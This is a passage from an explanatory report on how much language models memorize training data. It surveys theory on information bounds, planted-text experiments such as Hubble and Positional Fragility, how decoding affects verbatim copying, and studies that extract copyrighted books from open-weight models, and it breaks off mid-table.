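Real models also have limited capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-type models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so any improvement had to come from memorization. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, it could store about 29 billion bits, which is one bit for every 520 tokens if it is trained on 15 trillion tokens. It could store any particular page in full, but nowhere near all the rare pages in its training data. If text were like the problems in the proofs, such a model would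 fall well short of the best possible accuracy.

### How more examples reduce the burden

The theorem about singletons doesn't cover a subject with five or ten training examples. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, extended the theory to such cases. They consider a single cluster and ask whether a new point belongs to it or to a background distribution. Their measure, excess memorization, is the information that the model holds about its n training examples minus the information it holds about the cluster itself:

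$$\mathrm{mem}_n = I(M;X_{1:n}) - I(M;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the cluster. This is the same quantity as $I(X;M\mid P)$, written as a subtraction.

The argument builds on the data processing inequality, the basic fact of information theory that processing a record of something can't add information about it. For example, a summary of a witness's statement can't contain more information about the accident than the statement does. In the strong version of the inequality, processing always loses at least a certain share of the information.

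A new member of the cluster is related to the training examples only because they share a cluster, and the relation is weak. So for every bit that the model holds about the training examples, it holds at most a small fraction $\rho$ of a bit about the new one. Accurate classification requires some fixed amount of information $C$ about the new one, which depends on the error rate allowed. The model must therefore hold at least $C/\rho$ bits about the training examples. Some of this may be information about the cluster itself, which doesn't count as excess, but a second inequality of the same kind limits that share to $\tau$. This leaves

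$$\mathrm{mem}_n \ge \frac{1-\tau}{\rho}\, C$$

In the main application, each example is a list of d numbers, made by adding a large amount of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to a scaled-down copy of its cluster's center. The strength of the center's contribution is about d to the power −1/4, which is just enough for a learner to succeed with one example.

For d = 10,000, ignoring constants, that strength is 0.1, so the center accounts for 1% of the variance of each number. The correlation between matching numbers in two examples is then 0.01, and $\rho$ is the square of that, or 0.0001. The bound is about $1/\rho$, or 10,000 bits, so a model trained on one example must hold about one bit for each number in it. With n examples, $\rho$ grows roughly in proportion to n, and the bound becomes d/n.

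| Training examples from the cluster | Bits the model must hold (d/n) | Average per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

The lower bound holds for any number of examples. But Feldman and colleagues describe a learner that needs only about d/n bits (up to a logarithmic factor) only for n below a small constant times the square root of d. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the last row is at the edge of this range or just beyond it. A model trained on 100 examples must hold at least about 100 bits and may have to hold more.

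Their learner averages the training examples and keeps the first d/n numbers of the average. With one example, the model is essentially a copy of it. With ten, the model keeps 1,000 numbers, each an average over all ten examples, and contains no example in recognizable form.

For the cluster-labeling problem of Brown and colleagues, the bound falls much faster, as d/2^(2n), for n up to a small constant times log d, so each extra example cuts it to a quarter. The 12-feature example shows why. A feature that differs between two examples can't be one of the fixed ones, so each new example removes about half of the irrelevant features and about doubles the fixed features' share of those left. If the learner stores m of the remaining features, its evidence grows with m times that share, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of m. Doubling the share therefore cuts the m it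 needs to a quarter.

Despite this decline, some memorization is still required when singletons are rare. Suppose there are a million equally common Gaussian clusters and about 14 million training examples. Only about 14 clusters would have a single example, so the theorem about singletons would require almost no memorization. By the newer bound, a learner that does better than guessing still needs about d/14 bits for a typical cluster of 14 examples. Over a million clusters this is a lot of information, but only about 0.5% of the training data, so having to store something about nearly every example is compatible with storing very little of each.

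Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, proved that for every learning algorithm there is another that does not memorize and has comparable generalization error. This does not contradict the result above. They define generalization error as the gap between performance on training data and on new data, so a model that is bad at both can have a small generalization error. They say a model memorizes if someone could tell from it which examples were in the training data.

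Feldman and colleagues connect their problem to language models by treating next-token prediction as classification. Models represent a context internally as a long list of numbers, and similar contexts get similar lists. A rare subject is then a small cluster of points, and predicting well on it requires recognizing new members from only a few examples. This is an argument by analogy, and even if it holds, it shows little about whether a model must store a passage's wording. The d numbers would describe the model's internal representation of the passage, which could record that the passage is about reading a weather station's memory without recording its wording.

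### Recovering examples from a trained classifier

All these proofs are about information, which a model can hold in a form that nobody can use. If a model held a scrambled copy of an example that would take a thousand years to unscramble, every bit would still count toward the measure. Brown and colleagues left the general question of recovery to future work, but they did test recovery on data they generated from the cluster-labeling problem.

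One experiment used 500 examples with 1,000 features each, drawn from 500 equally common clusters that each fixed the values of about 17% of the features. Two kinds of classifier, logistic regression (which adds up weighted features) and a neural network with one hidden layer, both fitted the training data perfectly. On new examples from clusters with a single training example, logistic regression was wrong 2.7% of the time and the network 6.0%.

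The attacker could submit any list of features to the classifier and see the probability it gave to each label. The attacker also had the label of a singleton and tried to reconstruct its features in two ways. The first attack started from a random list and went through the features one at a time, keeping whichever value made the target label more probable. The second tried both values of each feature on many random lists and took a majority vote. Over 20 repetitions of the whole experiment, the attacks got the following share of features wrong, where blind guessing would get 50% wrong:

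| Classifier | One feature at a time | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| Neural network | 6.0% | 2.3% |

So ordinary training methods stored the singletons nearly whole, including the 83% of their features that were irrelevant, and simple attacks recovered them. About 750 steps into the neural network's training, the attack could already recover almost 90% of the singletons' bits, even though the network still misclassified nearly every new example from their clusters.

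The conditions favored the attacker. The features were random, so the classifier had no general pattern to rely on, and a single pass of the first attack takes 2,000 queries aimed at one label. In normal use, a person would submit a list of features and get back a cluster's label, which would never have produced a copy of a training example, even though the classifier had stored almost all of its training data.

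### From stored text to copied text

Unlike these classifiers, a language model produces outputs made of the same tokens as its training examples. Whether it would copy a stored passage depends on the probabilities it gives to that passage's tokens. The rest of this argument is an inference from how next-token prediction and decoding work, and is not in either set of proofs.

In a rare context, the best prediction depends on how many continuations would be right. Where the weather-station page has a function name, only one is right, so the best prediction puts nearly all the probability on the token that appeared in training. In the page's introductory sentence, many words would do equally well. Suppose there are 20. A model that gives 0.9 to the one its author happened to choose, and divides the rest evenly, has an average loss of about 7.2 bits at that point on new text, compared with 4.3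 bits for a model that treats all 20 alike. (Loss here is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.)

A model that predicted new text as well as possible would therefore memorize the function names but not the exact wording of the prose. However, training scores the model on the page itself, so memorizing the prose also lowers the training loss. Only experiments can determine how much of the prose a real model memorizes.

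Whether a model copies a passage it has stored depends on how its output is chosen. In the next-bit problem, when one bit in ten is wrong, a new copy agrees with the training example at a given position with probability 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 for both being right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for both being wrong). This is the best probability a model could assign to the training example's bit at that position. Under greedy decoding, a model with these probabilities would recite the entire 500-bit example, including its errors. Under sampling, it would reproduce all 500 bits about once in 10^43 tries.

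The same arithmetic applies to text. The table covers the case where each token of the training passage has the same probability, given the tokens before it, and is always the most likely next token.

| Probability of each token | 50 tokens, sampled intact | 500 tokens, sampled intact | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^199 | copies |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 1 in 10^23 | copies |
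| 0.99 | 60% | 0.7% | copies |
| 0.999 | 95% | 61% | copies |

Greedy decoding copies a training passage whenever each of its tokens is the most likely next token, even at a probability of 0.4, but sampling is likely to copy the passage only if the model gives every token a probability close to 1.

Greedy decoding also fails to reproduce a memorized passage exactly if the model ranks even one of its tokens second. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B. After a 50-token prompt, greedy decoding matched the training text for 36 tokens. The next training token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose another one and never returned to the text. When they sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model produced the exact continuation 16.2% of the time. *Estimating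 near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) likewise concludes that tests with greedy decoding systematically miss text that a model can reproduce.

Most products fall somewhere between greedy decoding and plain sampling. A common setting is the temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier when it is below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are squared and then rescaled to add up to 1. A token with probability 0.9 rises to at least 0.988, and the chance of sampling a passage of 50 such tokens intact rises from 0.5% to at least 54%, with no change to what the model has stored.

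The sample script on the weather-station page would contain both kinds of token. Suppose that 15 of 50 tokens belong to function names and have probability 0.99 each, while the other 35 belong to comments, variable names and layout choices and have probability 0.5 each. If the names stay that likely when the surrounding wording changes, plain sampling gets every name right 86% of the time. It reproduces all 50 tokens exactly about once in 40 billion tries. With greedy decoding, the same model copies the script word for word, provided that no alternative to any of those 35 tokens is more likely.

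## Texts planted in training data a known number of times

The chance that a model reproduces a passage word for word depends on the probabilities it gives the passage's tokens, which depend partly on how often it trained on the passage. Counts from real training data are a poor guide to how many repetitions are enough for copying, because an exact search misses copies with different spacing or punctuation, and a model may have been able to predict a widely repeated text without training on it. Several groups have therefore planted new texts in training data a known number of times and tested what the model could reproduce.

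### One exposure

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), the Stanford researchers who examined the liver-test list, planted texts in the training data of Pythia. Pythia is a family of models whose developers published the training data and many versions saved during training. The researchers collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages published after the cutoff for Pythia's training data. Starting from one saved version, they trained two copies further on the same data, except that the data for one copy included the new passages. Any difference between the two copies then comes from the planted passages.

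Their extraction test was generous. They prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from a passage, generated the next 64 tokens with greedy decoding, and kept the longest exact match from any prompt.

To measure the effect of one exposure, Huang and colleagues put a passage in the first batch (the group of examples that a model trains on in one step) and tested the model every 10 steps for 200 steps. With batches of 128 examples, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced at most about 12 tokens, or roughly nine words. When they shuffled the tokens of the passages, it reproduced about 5. Larger batches made the matches shorter, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. The experiment also favored memorization by starting with a fresh optimizer (the part of the training procedure that decides how far to move each parameter), which gives the first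 few batches an unusually large effect. They conclude that a model smaller than 6.9 billion parameters is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

Released models do reproduce some texts that seem to occur only once, however. Huang and colleagues checked 5,000 training texts and counted one as memorized if the model continued it correctly for 32 tokens from a prompt of at most 32. For the 6.9B model, 94% of the memorized texts occurred at least once in every 5 million examples, which works out at roughly 30 times over Pythia's whole training run. They read the remaining 6% by hand and found four patterns:

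- Templates (54%): the text follows a standard form, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary.
- Variations (21%): the text differs from more common ones in spacing, punctuation or small details of wording, so an exact count misses its near copies.
- Induction (17%): the text continues a sequence, such as a numbered list or a repeating phrase.
- Composition (8%): the text combines common patterns according to a rule that the prompt makes clear.

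These texts were therefore either more common than the count suggested or, like the liver-test list, not memorized at all. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) directly tested how often a model can produce a text it hadn't trained on. The researchers removed 1,000 sequences from the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters, and the model could still reproduce a significant number of them word for word. An extraction test that doesn't subtract this baseline will overstate how often one exposure is enough for memorization.

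### How many copies exact reproduction takes

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models from scratch on data containing 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies of each planted text. The texts included book passages, Wikipedia articles about recent events, invented biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and each had a matching model trained without the planted texts. The researchers chose the number of copies of each text at random, so the texts with 16 copies were no easier on average than the texts with one.

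One test compares the model's loss on planted passages with its loss on held-out passages. A stricter test requires exact reproduction and uses a measure called k-eidetic memorization. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) defines a string as k-eidetic memorized if it can be extracted from the model and appears in at most k training examples.

For Wikipedia passages, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss after 4 copies, but exact reproduction began to rise only at 16. Such a gap is expected because exact matching is strict. If the right token were the model's top choice at 97% of positions, and the misses fell at random, greedy decoding would get through 50 tokens without a miss only about 22% of the time. A model can therefore learn a lot about a passage from a few copies before it can reproduce the passage exactly.

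In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found a similar threshold with much longer texts. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, of which 2% came from old books. For each number of copies, they planted 500 excerpts of 8,192 tokens. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and compared its greedy continuation with the original. Below eight copies, no model reproduced more than 50 tokens exactly. The table shows the longest exact continuation in each case, with the number of excerpts that reached it in brackets.

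| Copies | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

With 128 copies, the 8B model recited about half of the excerpts to the end, while the 1B model produced long recitations in only a few cases. A large model can go from almost no recitation to a great deal within two or three doublings of the number of copies.

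von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, allowed for sampling in their test. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times, and prompted them with 100 tokens from random points in the excerpts. A passage counted as extractable if the model would produce its next 32 tokens exactly at least once in a thousand samples, which takes an average probability of about 0.81 per token. With ordinary training, 3,279 passages qualified, or about 1% of those tested, even though many had dozens of copies.

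They compared this with fill-in-the-middle training, which developers use to teach models to complete a gap in a code file. This method rearranges a document so that the model predicts a middle part after seeing the text before and after it. Each copy of an excerpt had its gap in a different place, so the model never saw exactly the same exercise twice. Fewer passages qualified overall (2,230). The number stayed low until there were many copies, but at 128 copies it slightly exceeded the number from ordinary training.

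### Dilution, timing and company

A given number of copies has less effect in a larger training set. Wei and colleagues planted the same texts in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The 8B model trained on the larger set memorized less at the same number of copies on nearly all their tests. They call this dilution and recommend it, along with removing duplicates, to protect sensitive data. As in Feldman's theorem, rarity is relative to the size of the training set, so a web page with four copies becomes rarer as the developer adds data on other subjects.

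Memorization also depends on when the texts appear in training, since models forget. Wei and colleagues trained 1B models in which the planted texts appeared during only part of the training. A model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. They therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training.

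This advice may depend on the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested timing in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion parameters, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Among the 10,003 training examples they planted records of invented customers, each with a random four-digit code that the model had to output but could not work out from its input. Afterwards they blanked out the code, had the model score all 10,000 possible codes, and noted the rank of the right one. If the model knew nothing about the codes, the typical rank would be about 5,000. They report these ranks on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them back to ordinary ranks.

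| Where the eight copies of each code appeared | Typical rank, constant learning rate | Typical rank, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 780 | 23 |
| Middle fifth | 23 | 35 |
| Last fifth | 1 | 4,000 |

With a constant learning rate, the model best memorized the codes that appeared last in training. When the learning rate fell towards the end, the last steps barely changed the model, so it retained almost nothing of the late codes.

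The result also depended on the other planted texts. In a run where every planted code had four copies, the typical rank was about 970. When some of the other codes had more copies, codes with four copies typically ranked first. The heavily repeated records may have taught the model to memorize the code at the end of records of this form, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Wei and colleagues found little interference between their planted books, biographies and test questions, perhaps because these had little in common. There is no fixed number of copies at which copying begins. For pages like the weather-station page, the number could depend on how many other pages in the data have the same layout.

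### What a model learns from one copy

One exposure doesn't produce long copies, but it can measurably affect short answers. Wei and colleagues planted questions from several standard tests, along with the correct answers. The tests included PopQA, which asks for facts; HellaSwag, which asks the model to choose the most sensible ending to a story; and PIQA, which asks it to choose the better way to do a household task. Models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on a question from any of these three after seeing it once.

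Models trained on planted test questions mostly did not do better on other questions from the same tests. They did slightly better than the twin models on unseen PopQA questions and some versions of HellaSwag, and worse on others. They also did worse on unseen questions from WinoGrande, where the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two candidates. WinoGrande questions come in pairs that differ slightly in wording. When the planted data contained one member of a pair, models did worse on the other member than on completely new questions. One would expect this if the models had linked the answer to the wording of the planted question without learning the reason for it.

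In Feldman's terms, this is label memorization of single examples. It also shows that subpopulation coupling, his further assumption that learning one example helps with similar ones, can fail in language models. If the weather-station page behaved like a planted WinoGrande question, a model trained on it could answer the exact question on the page and still get the owner's slightly different one wrong.

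Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that a model had stored something about examples it had seen only once. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, to type codes that went with particular screenshots, with the code itself masked. After a single copy, the right code typically ranked around 1,160th among 20,000 candidates, compared with around 10,000th by chance. When the data also included other codes with 8 or 16 copies, the code seen once ranked around 160th. Neither rank means that the model could have typed the code.

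That study showed that models mostly memorize what they can't work out from the rest of the input. In one version of the banking experiment, the customer's message included the code, and the model only had to copy it into its reply. After 64 copies, the model still had almost no memory of the codes and ranked them close to chance once the researchers blanked them out. When the message didn't include the code, the typical code ranked first by 16 copies. When the input contained the code in a disguised form, such as binary, the results generally fell in between.

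This fits Feldman's result that memorization is unnecessary for predictable labels. On the weather-station page, the function names are like the hidden codes, and most of the other text is more like a code that already appears in the input.

Wei and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies also show that a model may store a detail but fail to produce it when given the wrong prompt. Each biography listed facts such as birthplace, university and email address. After 16 copies, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied a missing fact almost every time when the prompt contained most of the biography, but its accuracy fell considerably when the prompt gave only the name. Accuracy also varied between kinds of facts, so a model could supply one fact from a biography and not another. When the researchers planted reworded versions instead of exact copies, the 8B model did better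 from the name alone at high levels of repetition than the model trained on exact copies. Exact repetition seems to make a document easier to recite, but a model can use the facts more easily if they are repeated in different words.

### Rare texts that models memorize

An experiment with books by Wei and colleagues tests part of the expectation that a model is more likely to copy on niche prompts, where little else in its training data is relevant. They planted passages from popular and unpopular books, judged by downloads, and expected the popular ones to be easier to memorize because other pages discuss them. The 1B model showed no noticeable difference, and the 8B model reproduced only slightly more from the popular books. For these passages, the rarity of the subject made little difference.

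Models memorize some texts that have only a few copies in the training data. Prashanth and colleagues call this recollection. They counted a text as memorized if Pythia, prompted with 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They call the memorization of texts with at least six copies recitation, and the memorization of predictable sequences reconstruction. Recollection's share of the memorized texts more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest, and it grew faster than the other two shares during most of the largest model's training.

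A recollected text can have up to five copies, so this growth is not direct evidence about single exposures. Much of the recollected prose is legal or liturgical and exists in many versions with nearly the same wording. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model memorizes the small differences between versions. The model may therefore have learned from a lot of similar text even when a passage has few exact copies.

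Their study also provides probably the best evidence for the expectation about niche prompts. They fitted a statistical model that predicts from a text's features whether Pythia has memorized it. Among recited and recollected texts, memorization was more likely when the prompt was surprising to the model and the continuation was not. Their explanation is that a strange prompt often occurs before only one continuation, and so provides "a unique index for the memorized sequence". A common opening such as "Chapter 1", by contrast, can precede many different texts.

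This is an interpretation of a fitted model's weights, since Prashanth and colleagues did not change prompts to test the effect. Unlike a niche request, their prompts also came straight from the training data. The pattern combines a strange prompt with an easy continuation, whereas the function names on the weather-station page are the hardest part to predict.

Huang and colleagues' results with shuffled passages suggest that a strange prompt is not enough to make a text easy to memorize. They planted original and shuffled passages once in every 50,000 examples and tested saved versions of two Pythia models after 20 or 40 repetitions. Nearly every version had memorized longer runs of the original passages than of the shuffled ones. If a strange prompt were enough, the shuffled passages should have been the easiest to memorize, because hardly any stretch of them occurs anywhere else. General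 knowledge of the language may account for part of the difference. In an experiment with the smallest model, a copy trained without the planted passages could predict about a quarter of the tokens that the copy trained with them had reproduced.

But shuffling makes the continuation as strange as the prompt, so the result doesn't directly contradict Prashanth and colleagues. To separate the effects of the prompt and the continuation, researchers could plant ordinary passages behind strange openings and strange passages behind ordinary openings. The evidence so far suggests that a strange prompt can help a model recall a text it has memorized, but that a strange text is harder to memorize.

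In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) investigated why some rare texts stay memorized without repetition. They took 32 memorized texts with more than five copies, 32 with up to five, and matching groups that Pythia had not memorized. They then simulated training steps at saved versions of the model and calculated how each step would change its predictions on these texts. Training on other data tended to undo what the model had learned about the heavily repeated texts, so it needed repeated exposure to retain them. For the rare memorized texts, other data had close to zero effect on average.

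At first sight this conflicts with Hubble, where models forgot planted texts that stopped appearing. But Eichin and colleagues started from texts that the finished model had memorized, so texts that later training had erased could not be in their sample. Wei and colleagues measured typical planted texts, including the forgotten ones. Both results can hold if a few rare texts happen to be stored where later training doesn't disturb them, while most are lost. (Eichin and colleagues also found that 10% to 20% of the texts listed as memorized by Pythia failed the same test on their computers, probably because of tiny numerical differences. An exact-match test can turn on a single close choice between two tokens.)

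The share of texts memorized after one exposure is easiest to measure in fine-tuning. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on a million sequences of 128 tokens, with one pass over each dataset. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, prompted with its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly, and they excluded sequences the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. Pythia 1.4B memorized 0.015% of the sequences from general web pages (about 150 in a million), 0.053% from books, 2.56% from code and 4.59% from emails from the company Enron.

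The higher rates don't necessarily reflect single exposures, because Borkar and colleagues attribute memorization of emails and chat logs largely to duplicated and templated text. Memorized sequences also shared more wording with the rest of the training data than other sequences did. Before fine-tuning a model, they could predict which sequences it would memorize, mainly from how well the original model already fitted each sequence and how much one training step improved that fit. Models therefore do reproduce ordinary web text after one pass, but this is very rare and more likely for texts that are easy to learn.

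### Where the prompt starts

Extraction tests usually prompt a model with the opening of a training text. Xu and colleagues found that when their prompt started further into an excerpt, the models reproduced much less of what followed, even for excerpts with 128 copies. They call this the offset effect. When prompts started at the beginning, short ones worked best for the 1B and 3B models, and the 8B model did well with any length. When prompts started later, all the models needed longer ones, and no length fully made up for the missing opening. Von Arx and Dieudonné also recovered significantly more from the beginnings of their excerpts than from random points.

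Xu and colleagues attribute this to the outsized role that the earliest tokens play in how language models use preceding text. They ruled out the special marker at the start of a document as the cause. A 1B model that could not see the marker recalled excerpts from the beginning just as well as before, and excerpts from later points only slightly better.

The offset effect matters for the owner of the weather station, whose request contains none of the page's opening words. In a chat, the product's instructions also usually come before the user's message, so even pasting in the first line of the page would not recreate the test conditions. In a similar test with fill-in-the-middle prompts, Von Arx and Dieudonné replaced the text before a gap with an unrelated passage. The model's recall of the missing part almost disappeared, even though the text after the gap was still correct.

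When the models in Xu and colleagues' study couldn't recall an excerpt, their output often became repetitive and incoherent, especially if the excerpt had few copies in the training data. These models had not been further trained to follow instructions, and greedy decoding is prone to loops, so a modern chatbot would probably do better. But a model may still respond to a rare prompt by copying, writing something new, or producing poor text.

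### Larger models

All the models trained from scratch in these experiments are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The largest publicly described training run with planted passages appears to be *Apertus* (2025), which trained two open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models were trained on. The developers planted book passages up to 128 times and found no verbatim memorization, although 128 copies had been enough for Xu and colleagues' 8B model to reproduce whole excerpts.

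The Apertus developers were trying to prevent copying, so their results don't isolate the effect of size. They used Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training calculation so that the model never learns to predict them. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced the method, and the Apertus developers used it to leave out about 2% of tokens. They also stopped planting passages before the last 3 trillion tokens of training. Given Wei and colleagues' results, both this long final stretch and the large amount of other data should have weakened memorization too, and we can't tell from Apertus how much each contributed.

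Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text, as the 8B models showed in both Hubble and Xu and colleagues' experiment. In Borkar and colleagues' fine-tuning tests on models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of memorized sequences grew in proportion to model size raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the data. At those rates, a model ten times as large memorizes 2.5 to 7 times as many sequences. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and this dilution reduces the effect of each copy. None of these experiments varies model size and data size far enough to determine which effect is larger for a page that occurs once among many trillions of tokens. Developers of the largest models seldom publish their training data, so outside researchers have to test released models on real texts, such as well-known books, usually without knowing how many copies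 the models trained on.

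## Two hundred books in open-weight models

Books are convenient for testing released models because they are long and range from widely quoted novels to manuals few people have read. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text 14 models could reproduce from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that several developers have used as training data. The researchers drew 100 at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, works by authors who were suing Meta, and a few academic titles.

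Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and calculate the probability it gives to every token. Ten of the 14 models were certainly trained on Books3: Pythia 12B and nine of Meta's Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The developers of three others (DeepSeek V1 67B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B) have not said whether they used it. Microsoft's Phi 4 served as a control because its developers left whole copyrighted books out of its training data. All 14 date from 2023 or 2024 and are models that continue a text, not chatbots.

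### The probability of a passage

Cooper and colleagues moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, 10 characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens as a prompt, would continue with exactly the next 50. They did this without generating any text. They ran the real passage through the model once and multiplied the probabilities of the last 50 tokens, each given the real text before it. The calculation assumes a common way of sampling, in which the model chooses among its 40 most likely tokens at each step. If any of the last 50 tokens falls outside those 40, the probability of the whole passage is zero.

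They count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check that a model can't reach this threshold just by writing fluent English, they also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after training had ended. Only boilerplate such as copyright notices and popular quotations reached it. In one of these books, a novel, no other passage reached even a trillionth of the threshold. The threshold is therefore cautious, and the results probably undercount what the models have memorized.

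A greedy test gives only a yes or a no, but the probability also shows how often a passage would come out. When Llama 1 30B gets the first half of a famous sentence about "careless people" from *The Great Gatsby*, it completes the sentence exactly 35.2% of the time. To get a passage of probability $p_z$ at least once, with certainty $P$, someone needs $n$ attempts, where

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p_z)}$$

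It takes 7 attempts to have a 95% chance of generating the "careless people" sentence at least once, and about 3,000 for a passage at the 0.1% threshold. A greedy test could still detect the second and miss the first, because, as Hayes and colleagues showed, it fails if even one token is only the model's second most likely. Low probabilities can also matter in a widely used product, because if a million people sent the same prompt, about 1,000 would receive a passage with a probability of 0.1%.

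### From almost nothing to almost everything

Cooper and colleagues define a book's extraction coverage as the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted passage. The table gives the coverage of eight books in five of the models.

| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 12.0% | 58.2% |
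| *On Liberty* | 23.1% | 73.1% | 90.8% | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 12.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 16.2% | 67.3% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 30.6% |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 0.6% | 7.8% | 72.7% | 4.4% | 33.9% |
| *The Alchemist* | 2.9% | 11.9% | 49.1% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.4% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

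Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the most. Its coverage was above 50% for 15 of the 200 books and below 1% for 91, with a median of about 1.2%. Even this median overstates what is typical of Books3, because the researchers chose many of the books for being famous. Among the 37 randomly drawn books whose authors' surnames begin with A to G, the median was about 0.4%, and only *The Alchemist* was above 10%.

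Larger models generally memorize more, but models of similar size differ widely. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B have nearly the same number of parameters, but the newer one covers almost three times as much of the first Harry Potter book. Meta trained it on about ten times as much text, so the dilution that Wei and colleagues observed should have reduced its memorization. The extra data may have contained more copies of the same books. Meta also trained on books from LibGen, another pirate library, and a larger web collection would contain more quotations and reposted chapters.

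Average rates show little of this variation. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on random passages from thousands of Books3 titles, about 0.6% were extractable. If all the books were equally long, the model could have reached that average by memorizing 1,200 of the 200,000 books completely and nothing else, or 0.6% of every book. The 200-book results are much closer to the first case. Neither a low average nor a few famous examples therefore show how likely the model is to copy a particular book.

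High coverage also doesn't guarantee that a model can recite a book from start to finish, since each test begins with 50 tokens of the real text. Cooper and colleagues tested full recitation with the first Harry Potter book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first chapter, and let it continue from its own output using beam search, a method that follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. Their only further help was to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. The result matched the 304-page book almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case that is not representative of most other books they tested. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed that commercial models can also reproduce long passages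 from books.

### Passages with small edits

An exact test rejects a continuation that differs from the book by one dash. A 2026 follow-up, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also counts continuations within five edits of the real 50 tokens, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token. The near-verbatim probability of a passage is the total probability of all these continuations.

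With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the original in only one or two places, too many to add up their probabilities one by one. Estimating a probability of 0.1% reliably by sampling would take about 100,000 outputs per passage. The researchers instead adapted beam search. At each step, the program keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, which leaves up to 800 complete continuations at the end. It then adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The total is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped some near matches. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produced the exact text 14.3% of the time and a version within five edits at least 71.6% of the time.

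On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, each change to the test raised the share of extractable passages:

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
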